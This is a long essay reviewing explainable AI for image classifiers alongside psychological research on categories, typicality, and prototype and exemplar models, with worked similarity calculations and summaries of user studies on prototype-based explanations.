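# Which explanations and generalisations people find reasonable, and what this means for explainable AI

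## Categories, explanations and what "reasonable" means

Explainable AI is research on how to tell people why an AI system produced a particular output. Psychologists have worked for much longer on the related questions of which explanations people accept from one another and which conclusions about new cases they draw from old ones. Both fields are relevant when someone wants to know why a machine gave a particular answer.

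An image classifier is a program that receives a photograph and returns a label. It learns to do this from thousands of photographs that people have labelled. If someone gives it a picture of a black-and-white bird on a lawn and it returns "magpie", they may want to know why. Designers have come up with at least five kinds of answer.

The answer can be a picture, such as a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the pixels that contributed most to the label. The tail and the white belly might be red and the lawn dark. The colours represent feature attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

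An explanation can be a rule, such as "if the bird has a white belly and a very long tail, label it a magpie". In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), experts write the logical rules in advance and the method selects among them for each image. The rules in *AtomEx* (2026) are scorecards on which groups of image regions earn points when they cover enough of the photograph. The card for a program that detects beagles gives one group five points and four other groups two points each, and the program reports a beagle when the total is at least six. An image can reach that total with the five-point group and any one of the others, or with three of the two-point groups.

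The program can also show similar past images, from which the user is meant to infer that this bird is a magpie because those were. A more detailed version draws a box around one part of the new photograph, such as the tail, and shows a tail from an old photograph beside it. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, mocked up both versions for Merlin, a bird-identification app with more than a million downloads, and showed them to 20 of its users.

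A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, as in "It would have been a crow if the belly had been black." For images, this is usually an edited photograph. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) gives the example of the smallest edit that changes a model's answer from "Blue jay" to "Cardinal". The method in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) searches for the region of the image that led the model to predict one species rather than another.

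Last, an explanation can be a sentence of text. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a system that labels a photograph of a water bird "western grebe" and adds that the bird has "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye".

The kind of explanation a person gets depends more on the designer than on the machine. For example, *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) prompts vision-language models to justify a classification as a free-form sentence, a list of features or if-then rules.

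### The terms, on this one case

A category is a set of things that people treat as the same kind, such as magpies. People find some members better examples than others, which psychologists call typicality. An image classifier separates images that get the label "magpie" from images that do not, but this boundary is not guaranteed to match the category as people understand it.

The step from the old photographs to the new one is an inductive argument, in which known cases make a conclusion likelier without proving it. Most reasoning from evidence is inductive. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, notes that deduction settles a question only occasionally, as when a result contradicts a hypothesis. People who read an explanation also reason inductively. Someone who has read "because of the white belly" will expect the program to recognise the next white-bellied magpie, and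 perhaps to miss one photographed from behind. Findings about generalisation bear on explanation because an explanation of one output is evidence about later ones.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) uses a definition from philosophy, in which an explanation is an answer to a why-question. But "why a magpie?" can mean either what makes the bird a magpie or what made the program output that label. Hendricks and colleagues make the same distinction. An "introspection" explanation would report that a certain filter in the network had a high activation, while a "justification" explanation reports visible evidence that fits the label, such as red eyes. They built a system that gives justifications because they thought non-experts would find these more useful. Their training procedure rewards sentences that resemble human descriptions of the bird and that let a second network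 identify the species, but it doesn't reward naming the features that influenced the classifier's output.

Much of the later argument depends on two terms, plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. Suppose the classifier has learned that magpie photographs tend to have lawns in them, and relies on the grass. The explanation "Because it has a white belly and a long tail" would then be correct about the bird and convincing to a birdwatcher, but false about how the classifier identified it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the general point that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion another way. Language models do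 produce fluent explanations of this kind, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and regard strict faithfulness as a "unicorn". An explanation approximates what the network computed and so loses information, so the two will diverge for some inputs. They want researchers to work out when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

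### Four ways to be reasonable

Someone who calls an explanation reasonable may mean that it is satisfying, that it is probably true, that it is actually true of the system, or that it helps with a decision or a prediction. An explanation can easily have some of these qualities without the others. For example, "The program's output was magpie because magpie got the highest score" is true of almost any classifier and everyone would believe it, but it is useless and satisfies nobody. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* gives a similar example from sport, in which the San Francisco Forty-Niners lost the 2020 Super Bowl "because they scored fewer points".

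In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They wrote a short questionnaire to measure it, with items such as whether the explanation seems complete and has enough detail. To check that the questionnaire could tell good explanations from bad, they gave eight volunteers good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. Good versions averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a large difference but, with so few raters, not a statistically significant one. The test was also easy, because the bad versions lacked detail and contained irrelevant material and mistakes.

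Probability is a different standard. *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a University of Pittsburgh handout, describes Peter Lipton's distinction between the "likeliest" explanation, which is most probably true, and the "loveliest", which would give the most understanding if it were true. Lipton held that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. If he is right, a satisfying explanation will also tend to seem probable, and a person's confidence in it is weak evidence that it is correct.

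An explanation is faithful if it is true of the system, and asking people does not help to establish this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge by eye whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and need no explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as erasing the parts of the input that the heatmap marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still described assessing faithfulness as an open problem in 2026.

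Usefulness depends on what the person is trying to do. The Merlin users whom Kim and colleagues interviewed were curious about the technology, but few would have gone to much trouble to learn about it. They all wanted practical information, such as when to trust an identification or how to take a photograph the app could handle. Many also hoped to get better at identifying birds themselves. *AtomEx* tests more directly whether an explanation helps people predict what a program will do. Participants in its user study see a scorecard and six solved examples, then predict the program's yes or no on new photographs without ever learning which category it detects.

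A useful explanation need not be faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But the highlights would still misrepresent how the system reached its answers.

A satisfying explanation need not be useful. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the age at which fictional Americans should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone did ten practice rounds and saw the best answer after each. One group received no explanations, a second read "actionable" explanations with real information about how the best age is determined, and a third read "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but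 add no information. Everyone then did ten test rounds without help. The actionable group made smaller errors than the placebic group (p = .0025) and earned higher bonuses than both other groups. Its errors were also smaller than those of the group without explanations, but not significantly so (p = .073). The placebic group was nevertheless as satisfied as the actionable group. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand and the "AI" was a pension calculator, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using satisfaction ratings to judge explanations than for any particular method of explaining AI.

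Even people's feeling that they can predict a system is a poor measure of whether they can. In *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), whether participants predicted correctly had no significant effect on how predictable they found the system, although their ratings did help to forecast whether they would be correct. Participants also rated the system as more predictable when they saw saliency maps than when they saw bar charts.

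### What experiments usually measure

*It's Tricky to Build an Explanation Machine*, an essay from the Psychonomic Society, describes the dominant method for studying explanations in psychology as asking participants which of two explanations they like more. This method has revealed many stable preferences, but in daily life people seldom have explanations to choose from and must produce their own.

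Studies of AI systems are more mixed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted 97 user studies by what they measured. Trust was the most common measure, with 31 studies. Another 25 tested whether people understood the model, 22 asked people whether they understood it, about 20 measured how well person and machine performed together, and ten measured satisfaction (a study can count more than once). Tests of usefulness are therefore fairly common, but they give less favourable results than self-reports. Across these studies, explanations raised the understanding people reported but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

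Researchers rely on questionnaires to measure the quality of the explanation itself. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles and found six groups of measures. Five consist mainly of self-reports, and the sixth consists of logged behaviour such as clicks and time spent. Of the inherent qualities of explanations, studies most often measured accuracy or fidelity to the model. If users supply that rating, then by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it measures plausibility, because it shows whether users think the explanation is true.

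Much explainable AI research does not test explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could confirm a human study in only 128 (0.7%). Many of those 128 just asked participants whether the method seemed explainable. The 0.7% is probably too low, because the search caught human studies only if the title or abstract mentioned them in certain phrases. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five included an evaluation with users, still a small share for a field that is meant to help people understand AI.

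### Miller's proposal

People already expected the expert systems of the 1980s to explain their recommendations. These programs gave advice by applying rules drawn from human specialists, and their designers wrote a good deal about how to explain it. Interest in explanation then faded, and returned when neural networks trained on data began to make decisions that nobody could explain by pointing to a list of rules.

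In 2017 Miller, Howe and Sonenberg complained in *Explainable AI* that the new researchers were building explanations for themselves. They scanned a reading list of 23 papers for a workshop on the subject. Of the 17 they judged relevant, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, set out to fill this gap with a much longer review that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Much of the present line of work starts from that review, which circulated from 2017 and appeared in its final form in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in February 2019.

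Miller's best-known claim is that explanations are contrastive: people ask why something happened rather than something else. Miller calls this other outcome, which is often left unspoken, the foil. If the person expected "crow", the bird's white belly is a good answer, because crows have none. The white plumage doesn't help someone who expected "great spotted woodpecker", since that bird has white plumage too, but the long tail does. A contrast can also make explaining easier, because the explainer needs to give only the difference between the two cases. Not all philosophers agree that every why-question has a foil. Miller reports Van Bouwel and Weber's view that people who are merely curious sometimes want to know how a plain fact came about. Experiments on machine explanations have since tested the contrastive claim.

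According to Miller, explanations are also selected. The complete cause of the label "magpie" would include every number in the network and every photograph in its training data, but people want only one or two causes, and they have biases in how they pick them. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) tries to show why such selection makes sense by deriving it from the purpose of communicating, so that a good explanation fits what its receiver will go on to do. Miller similarly claims that explanations are social, because the explainer transfers knowledge based on a guess about what the other person already believes. An ornithologist and a child should therefore get different answers about the magpie. Miller accepts that the explainer's aims matter too, and that a less likely but more convincing explanation might sometimes be better when the aim is to win trust.

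The remaining claim is that probabilities persuade people less than causes do. Miller grants that truth and likelihood matter, but holds that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless a cause comes with it. This claim is awkward to apply to classifiers. In a dialogue Miller invented to illustrate the review, a program has labelled a picture "Spider", and the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs. The program replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had that label. By Miller's account, this answer should disappoint the user because it is only a statistical generalisation. But the program learned everything from labelled examples, so the answer also gives a large part of the cause.

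The evidence for all these claims comes mainly from people explaining things to each other. To apply it to machines, Miller relies on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents, and so will expect the same kind of explanation from them as from a person. This prediction about users needed to be tested in separate experiments.

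## How people decide what belongs to a category

Someone who accepts "magpie" as the right label must already have some way of telling magpies from other birds. The oldest account is that they know a definition. Psychologists call this the classical view, and *The Classical View* (Smith and Medin, 1981) traces it to Aristotle. Each feature in the definition is necessary, so every member has it, and the features together are sufficient, so anything that has them all is a member. A square, for example, is a closed figure with four equal sides and equal angles. If all categories worked like this, no member would be a better example than any other.

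People have had trouble defining everyday categories by features that all members, and only members, share. Ludwig Wittgenstein's famous example is "game". Solitaire has no teams, ring-around-a-rosy has no winner, and professional football may not amuse its players. Whistling is amusing but isn't a game. Smith and Medin think this argument is good but not decisive, because someone could still find a definition where others have failed. They also point out that a person might know only part of a definition, or might know two. For example, a tomato is a fruit by a technical definition, because it has seeds, and a vegetable by its role in meals.

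### Typical and untypical members

In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, began asking people how good an example of a category something was. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975), 209 students rated 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, such as fruit and furniture, from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example, or not a member at all). The instructions called a retriever "a very doggy dog" and a Pekinese a less doggy one. When Rosch randomly split the students in half, the two groups' average ratings correlated at .97 or higher. Averages over a hundred people hide a lot of individual disagreement, but in nine of the ten categories 95% of the students gave the top-rated member a 1.

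Typicality ratings predict how quickly people confirm that a member belongs to its category. For example, people confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "a penguin is a bird". Typicality also affects how readily people extend a fact about one member to the others. Some AI systems explain a classification by showing the user a prototype.

Category membership itself is sometimes unclear. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and asked them in two separate sessions whether the first belonged to the second. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about intermediate cases like bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions.

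In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) investigated what makes some members of a category more typical than others. They took up Wittgenstein's suggestion that the members of a category are like relatives, who share various traits without all sharing any one of them. They took 20 members from each of six categories and had 400 students list the attributes of six items each, with 90 seconds per item. They scored each attribute by the number of category members that had it, so an attribute shared by 12 of the 20 vehicles was worth 12 points to each of those vehicles. A member's family resemblance was the total for all its attributes.

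Ranking the members by this total gave nearly the same order as the typicality ratings, with rank correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons. No category had more than one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and some of those attributes were useless as definitions ("you eat it", for fruit). But the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis think people insist that a definition must exist, even when they can't produce one, because the examples that come to mind first have a lot in common.

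The students had learned these categories long before the experiment, so the correlations can't show that shared attributes cause typicality. Rosch and Mervis also invented categories of letter strings and controlled how much the strings overlapped. People learned a string more easily, recognised it faster and rated it as more typical when it shared more letters with its own category and fewer with the rival one.

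People who think categories have definitions can still explain some of these results. Smith and Medin warn that response times depend on how people use a concept as well as on what it contains. Someone could know a good definition of "bird" but recognise birds by a quicker check that robins pass more easily than penguins. The family resemblance results are harder to explain, though a defender of definitions could say that students list the features they use for recognition and leave out more abstract, defining ones.

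### The basic level

A magpie is also a bird and an animal, so a person has to choose how specific to be. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that one level is usually the most natural. They had 200 students list attributes for 90 names at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. Each name was given to 20 students, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. "Furniture" had three attributes, names like "chair", "table" and "lamp" averaged nine, and more specific names like "kitchen chair" averaged 10.3. Going from furniture to chair therefore adds most of the information, and Rosch and colleagues called this middle level basic.

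One explanation uses cue validity, which is the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. Each category gets a total, which is the sum of the cue validities of all its features. The total is highest for chairs. It is low for furniture, because pieces of furniture have few features in common, and low for kitchen chairs, because they share most of their features with living-room chairs.

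People are also fastest at matching objects to basic-level names. In another experiment, 45 students heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later and pressed a key to report whether the two matched. When the name was correct, they took 535 milliseconds on average for basic names, 591 for broader ones and 659 for more specific ones. The specific names were often longer ("cross-cutting hand saw"), which may account for some of their extra time, but length can't explain why "tool" was slower than "hammer".

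Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level for living things to be sparrow, trout and maple, based on anthropologists' work on how people name plants and animals. For their students, it was bird, fish and tree. They wondered whether an ichthyologist would have listed enough about trout to move the basic level down. If expertise does work this way, a birdwatcher may naturally answer "magpie" where most other people would choose something less specific.

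### Prototypes and exemplars

None of this is a theory of how the mind classifies things, and Rosch said it wasn't meant to be. Two kinds of model try to provide one.

In a prototype model, people form a summary of each category, such as the average of its members, and put a new item in the category whose summary is nearest. The main evidence came from experiments with artificial categories, in which people studied variations on a prototype without seeing the prototype itself. When they later saw the prototype, they classified it about as quickly and accurately as the items they had studied. After several days, they had forgotten more about the studied items than about the prototype. It looked as if they had extracted an average of the studied items and remembered it.

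Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that people could do all this without an average. In their exemplar model, people store individual members of a category and compare new items with them. An unseen prototype is easy to classify because it resembles so many of the stored members. Medin and Schaffer also proposed that each mismatched feature multiplies the similarity of two things by a number between 0 and 1, so one important mismatch can outweigh any number of matches. For example, a mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but nobody counts it as human because it isn't alive.

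Robert Nosofsky developed this into the generalised context model, which places items in a space and works with the distances between them. In Nosofsky's *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

similarity = exp(−c × distance)

The number c sets how steeply it falls. If the distance is the sum of the differences on each dimension, the exponential turns that sum into a product, which gives back Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule. The probability that someone puts the new item in category A is then:

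P(A) = (summed similarity to A's exemplars) ÷ (summed similarity to all exemplars)

The prototype and exemplar models often agree, but they can differ when a category has an outlying member. Suppose that items vary only in size. Category A has members at 1, 1 and 10, category B has members at 6, 7 and 8, and a new item has size 10. A's average is 4 and B's is 7. The new item is 6 away from A's average and only 3 away from B's, so the prototype model puts it in B. The exemplar model, with c = 1, compares it with each stored member:

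| Stored member | Category | Distance from 10 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | A | 9 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | B | 4 | 0.018 |
| 7 | B | 3 | 0.050 |
| 8 | B | 2 | 0.135 |

The similarities add up to about 1.000 for A and 0.203 for B, so the probability of A is 1.000 ÷ 1.203, or about 0.83. The exact match at 10 makes A the more probable category, and the two members at 1 contribute almost nothing. An AI system that explains a label by showing similar past photographs encourages its user to reason in much the same way.

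But the answer depends on c. With c = 0.1, distant members count for much more, and the probability of A drops to about 0.45. Researchers usually choose such parameters to fit their data, so it is hard to refute an exemplar model with a single example. It is better to test for a pattern that one model predicts and the other rules out.

Medin and Schaffer designed their first experiment as such a test. Thirty-two people learned to sort six cards into two categories. The cards differed in shape, size, colour and position, each with two possible values, so four digits describe each card. Category A was 1111, 1010 and 0101, with 1111 as its prototype. Category B was 0000, 1011 and 0100, with 0000 as its prototype. People then sorted new cards, including 0111 and 1000. Card 0111 differs from the A prototype only in the first feature, and 1000 differs from the B prototype only in that same feature,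 so a prototype model predicts that people will call 0111 an A as often as they call 1000 a B. But 0111 is also one feature away from two studied A cards and from no B card, while 1000 is one feature away from one card in each category. If every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, the exemplar model gives a probability of 0.82 that 0111 goes in A and only 0.56 that 1000 goes in B.

People were indeed more confident about 0111, and the other two pairs of new cards showed the same pattern. The overall effect was modest (p < .05), and some people seem to have used a special strategy for position, which prevented an exact fit. Three further experiments also favoured the exemplar model.

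### Similar in what respect?

Prototype and exemplar models both depend on similarity, but the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity means nothing until someone says in what respect two things are similar. A magpie and a teapot both weigh less than one tonne, less than two tonnes, and so on, so they have endlessly many properties in common. In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin used this argument against similarity-based theories of concepts. If people must pick out the relevant features before they can compare anything, then an explanation of how they classify should cover how they choose those features, and similarity might be as much a result of having a concept as a cause of it.

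*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) is a partial defence of similarity, co-written by the Medin of the exemplar model. Medin and his colleagues concede that similarity changes a great deal with context and knowledge. People judge a snake and a raccoon to be much less alike when they have no particular context in mind than when they are thinking about pets. Novices in physics group problems by surface features, while experts group them by underlying principle. Typicality also changes with context. In *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, Medin and Shoben (1988) found that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. Someone who just took a prototypical spoon and changed its material to wood would wrongly expect the typical wooden spoon to be small.

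People sometimes go against overall similarity. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kolstad and Baillargeon with infants of 10 to 12 months. Infants who had no specific knowledge of how cups work generalised from one container to another by overall similarity. Those who had learned that a container's bottom helps to hold its contents generalised by that function instead. The mannequin is a similar case for adults. An exemplar model can handle it if a mismatch in being alive reduces similarity almost to zero, but then the modeller has supplied the knowledge that being alive matters more than shape.

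According to the view that concepts rest on theories, this knowledge is part of the concept. Someone's concept of a bird would include some idea of why birds have wings and feathers, which they would use to decide which features to take seriously. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* describes a related complaint that prototypes adjust passively to whatever a person meets and leave little room for deliberate revision. The theory view accounts better for such revision, but it is much less precise and gives no formula for how likely someone is to put card 0111 in category A.

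Medin and colleagues reply to Goodman that similarity is flexible without being arbitrary. They propose that comparing two things helps to settle the respects in which people compare them. When told that a cloud is like a sponge, five-year-olds typically answer that both are round and fluffy, while adults typically answer, without being told to look for this relation, that both hold water and give it back later. This is a good reason to keep similarity in psychology, and it helps to explain why people's similarity ratings agree as well as they do. It is a weaker answer to Murphy and Medin, because finding a respect in which two things are alike doesn't establish that it matters for category membership, and clouds and sponges are different kinds of thing even though both hold water.

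### Models that combine the two

A person could represent a category by a single average, by a separate record of every member, or by something in between, such as several clusters of members. In John Anderson's rational model of categorisation, the learner assigns each new item to the cluster that most probably produced it, or starts a new cluster. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that Medin and Schaffer's context model is a special case of Anderson's, in which each cluster contains a single member.

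People may also move along this range as they learn. In a 1998 experiment by Smith and Minda, 16 people sorted 14 nonsense words into two categories over 560 trials. Most of the words were close to their category's prototype, but each category had one exception that looked as if it belonged to the other. At first people put the exceptions in the wrong category, as a prototype model predicts. About halfway through they began to get them right, which suggests that they had memorised those words.

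MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, try to get both kinds of behaviour from one principle. Their program, a version of a 1980s system called Cobweb, arranges concepts in a tree. The leaves are single remembered items, and each concept higher up records how common each feature is among the items below it, much like a prototype. When a new item arrives, the program sorts it down the tree. At each branch it can add the item to an existing concept, start a new one, merge two concepts or split one. It picks whichever option gives the highest mutual information between concepts (c) and items' features (x):

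I(X, C) = sum over all x and c of p(x, c) × log[p(x, c) ÷ (p(x) × p(c))]

This measures how much knowing an item's concept reveals about its features, so it resembles Rosch's idea that good categories are informative. To predict a missing feature, such as the category label, the program combines predictions from up to 100 relevant concepts anywhere in the tree.

MacLellan and colleagues ran the program on three classic datasets. In the first, from 1977, people had sorted fictional individuals into clubs. They did best on prototypes they had never seen, and so did the program. It also reproduced the main effects in Medin and Schaffer's first two experiments. For the first of these experiments, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's confidence ratings, compared with 0.91 for Anderson's model. With only 12 cards to rank, a few swapped places could produce that difference.

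The third set was Smith and Minda's. The program did shift from misclassifying the exceptions to classifying them correctly, but this depended on a smoothing parameter, which sets how strongly the program assumes at the start that all feature values are equally common. MacLellan and colleagues used a value of 1 for the first set of data, 0.1 for the second and 2 for the third. With values below 0.6, the program classified the exceptions correctly from the first stage of training, so there was no shift. The theory therefore allows for the shift but doesn't predict when, or whether, it will happen. In all three sets, the experimenters had chosen the features in advance, such as a card's colour or a club member's age, so a good fit doesn't show how people find the relevant features for themselves.

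## Explaining a machine's classification by examples and prototypes

If people sort new things by comparing them with typical or remembered members of a category, then showing such members seems a natural way to explain a machine's classification. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) make this argument in *Overlooked and Underutilized* about programs that work on tables of data, such as loan applications. They hold that people categorise by comparing a thing with a "mental centroid", or central example, whereas a classifier draws boundaries between categories. People must therefore translate an explanation based on boundaries. An example needs less translation, so people without technical training should understand it better.

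The claim about how people categorise is only partly right, since exemplar models predicted people's choices better than prototype models in several experiments. The case for showing examples still largely holds, because both kinds of model rely on similarity, but the result affects which examples to show. The claim about translation is weaker, because if the program's measure of similarity differs from the person's, the person has to translate the example too.

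### How the methods work

The simplest method finds the training examples nearest to the new case and shows them. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes how a user can reason from them. The user sees that an old case has nearly the same attributes as the new one, and so expects the program's outputs for the two to be close, and perhaps the true values as well. With several old cases, the user can take an average that gives more weight to the more similar ones:

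estimate = sum of (similarity × value) ÷ sum of similarities

Suppose a program values a house using three comparable houses that sold for £300,000, £320,000 and £400,000, and whose similarities to it are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The average weighted by similarity is about £314,000, while a plain average would be £340,000. As in the generalised context model, more similar cases get more weight.

The designer still has to decide how to measure similarity. Two photographs can match closely pixel by pixel and be far apart in the network's internal features, or the reverse. Some methods pair a network with a nearest-neighbour search, as *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) does to show people three neighbours for each handwritten digit in Kannada, an Indian script. But a training example can be similar to the input without having had much effect on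 the output. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) instead estimates how much each training example influenced the output, ranks the whole training set by these estimates and selects between one and 25 examples to show.

Other methods represent a category by a few cases, called prototypes, chosen so that most members are close to one of them. Some also add "criticisms", which are members that the prototypes represent badly. If 90 of 100 magpie photographs show the bird standing and 10 show it in flight, a single prototype would be a standing magpie. The flying magpies are furthest from it, so one of them becomes the criticism and shows the user that the category is broader than the prototype suggests.

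ProtoPNet, a network from 2019, builds the comparison into the classifier itself and works with parts of images. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, describe a version trained on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. A neural network turns the photograph into a grid of regions, each with its own list of numerical features.
2. The program compares these regions with prototypes it has learned, ten for each species and 2,000 in all.
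3. For each prototype, it finds the closest region and converts the distance into a similarity score.
4. It multiplies the scores by weights, adds them up for each species and outputs the species with the highest total.

Training pulls each photograph towards at least one prototype of its own species and pushes it away from those of other species. A prototype is only a list of numbers, so the program matches it to the nearest region in a training photograph and can show the user that region with the message "this looks like that".

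The conversion from distance to similarity matters a good deal. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for a related network that controls driving and game-playing agents:

similarity = log[(d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)]

Here d is the distance and ε is a very small number. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores about 9.2, a match at distance 1 scores 0.69, and one at distance 3 scores 0.11. With equal weights, one perfect match outweighs a dozen matches at distance 1.

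Since the output is a sum of these scores, the matches are part of ProtoPNet's calculation, so there is more reason to consider them a faithful explanation than a sentence written afterwards. The picture of a match can still mislead. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Prototype Learning* that the features of one region usually depend on a much larger area of the image, so a box around a bird's tail may leave out pixels that affected the score. They reviewed 101 medical-imaging papers that use prototypes in some way. Only 26 of the methods show users parts of images or whole cases as explanations, and only four of those papers test whether the explanations are faithful.

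Among later networks, ProtoTree (2021) arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, and PIP-Net (2023) lets people switch off prototypes that represent shortcuts. All of these networks need special training, and *This looks like what?* (2025) concluded that such models were not yet competitive with methods that explain an ordinary network after it has been trained. *EPIC* (2025) avoids the special training by extracting prototypes from an existing classifier. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes the prototypes with an image generator, so it needs no photographs. This protects privacy when the training data are, say, medical scans, but a generated picture can't show the user a real case that the classifier learned from. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) keeps an existing vision network fixed and describes each image with at most 16 parts from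 a learned dictionary of 1,024. A simple classifier that uses only these descriptions gets 83.2% of ImageNet photographs right, compared with 83.4% for one that uses the original network's features.

### Whether people see the same similarity

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" spares people the work of interpreting it only if the two things look alike to them. Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the region the program had matched with it. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the program's own scores was 0.06, which is almost no relationship. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were negative in both tasks, though not significantly.

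Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, thought this test was flawed because people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently and the rectangles marking the regions often covered more than the program had responded to. They outlined the regions more exactly and asked online workers for simpler judgements about six part-prototype networks, trained on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives. In one experiment, workers judged whether a prototype marked a relevant part of the animal or car. In another, they judged whether the prototype and the matched region showed the same thing. In a third, they tried to predict the program's output from its ten strongest matches.

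| Network | Prototypes judged good | Matches judged similar | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

Davoodi and colleagues confirmed the problem with a different method. People found most prototypes sensible, but they rejected more than half of every network's matches. Nearly all of TesNet's prototypes were acceptable, but even its matches looked right only 43% of the time.

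Davoodi and colleagues explain this by noting that a network only needs each photograph to be closer to a prototype of the right category than to those of the wrong ones, and the photograph needn't be close to any of them. The network does compare photographs with prototypes, but not in the way a person would. In one case TesNet sorted photographs into the seven groups of cats and dogs with about 88% accuracy using a single prototype for each group, although its matches looked very unlike the prototypes.

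One response is to change the network until its similarities make sense to its users. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users flag a prototype whose matches seem to show different things and sort those matches into two groups. The program then splits the prototype in two, and users judge whether the new prototypes are more consistent. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), users can remove prototypes instead. The researchers added distracting patches to bird photographs and trained a network on them, and 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes clearly responded to the patches. A user who sees such a prototype can delete it immediately, which is hard to do with an ordinary network, but may have to look through a great many prototypes to find it. These methods are more promising than choosing nicer pictures, because they change what the program computes as well as what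 the user sees.

### Liking, predicting and catching errors

An explanation that needs some translation might still be easier to understand than the alternatives. User studies have tested this in very different ways, and their results depend heavily on what they measured.

Borycki and colleagues mainly measured whether people liked the prototypes and could match them to photographs. In an online questionnaire, people rated how similar the generated prototypes were to a photograph and chose the set that best explained it. In one task, they chose between prototypes for a class that the network strongly associated with the photograph and prototypes for a random class. On ImageNet, they chose the intended set 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% with EPIC and 59% with another method, InfoDisent. The paper doesn't report how many people took part. People also ranked the three methods,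 with average ranks of 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC. The paper reports the small gap between ProDG and InfoDisent as significant, but apparently not the much larger gap between ProDG and EPIC. Those two results are hard to reconcile, so the ranking deserves little weight. None of the tasks tested whether people could tell when the classifier was wrong.

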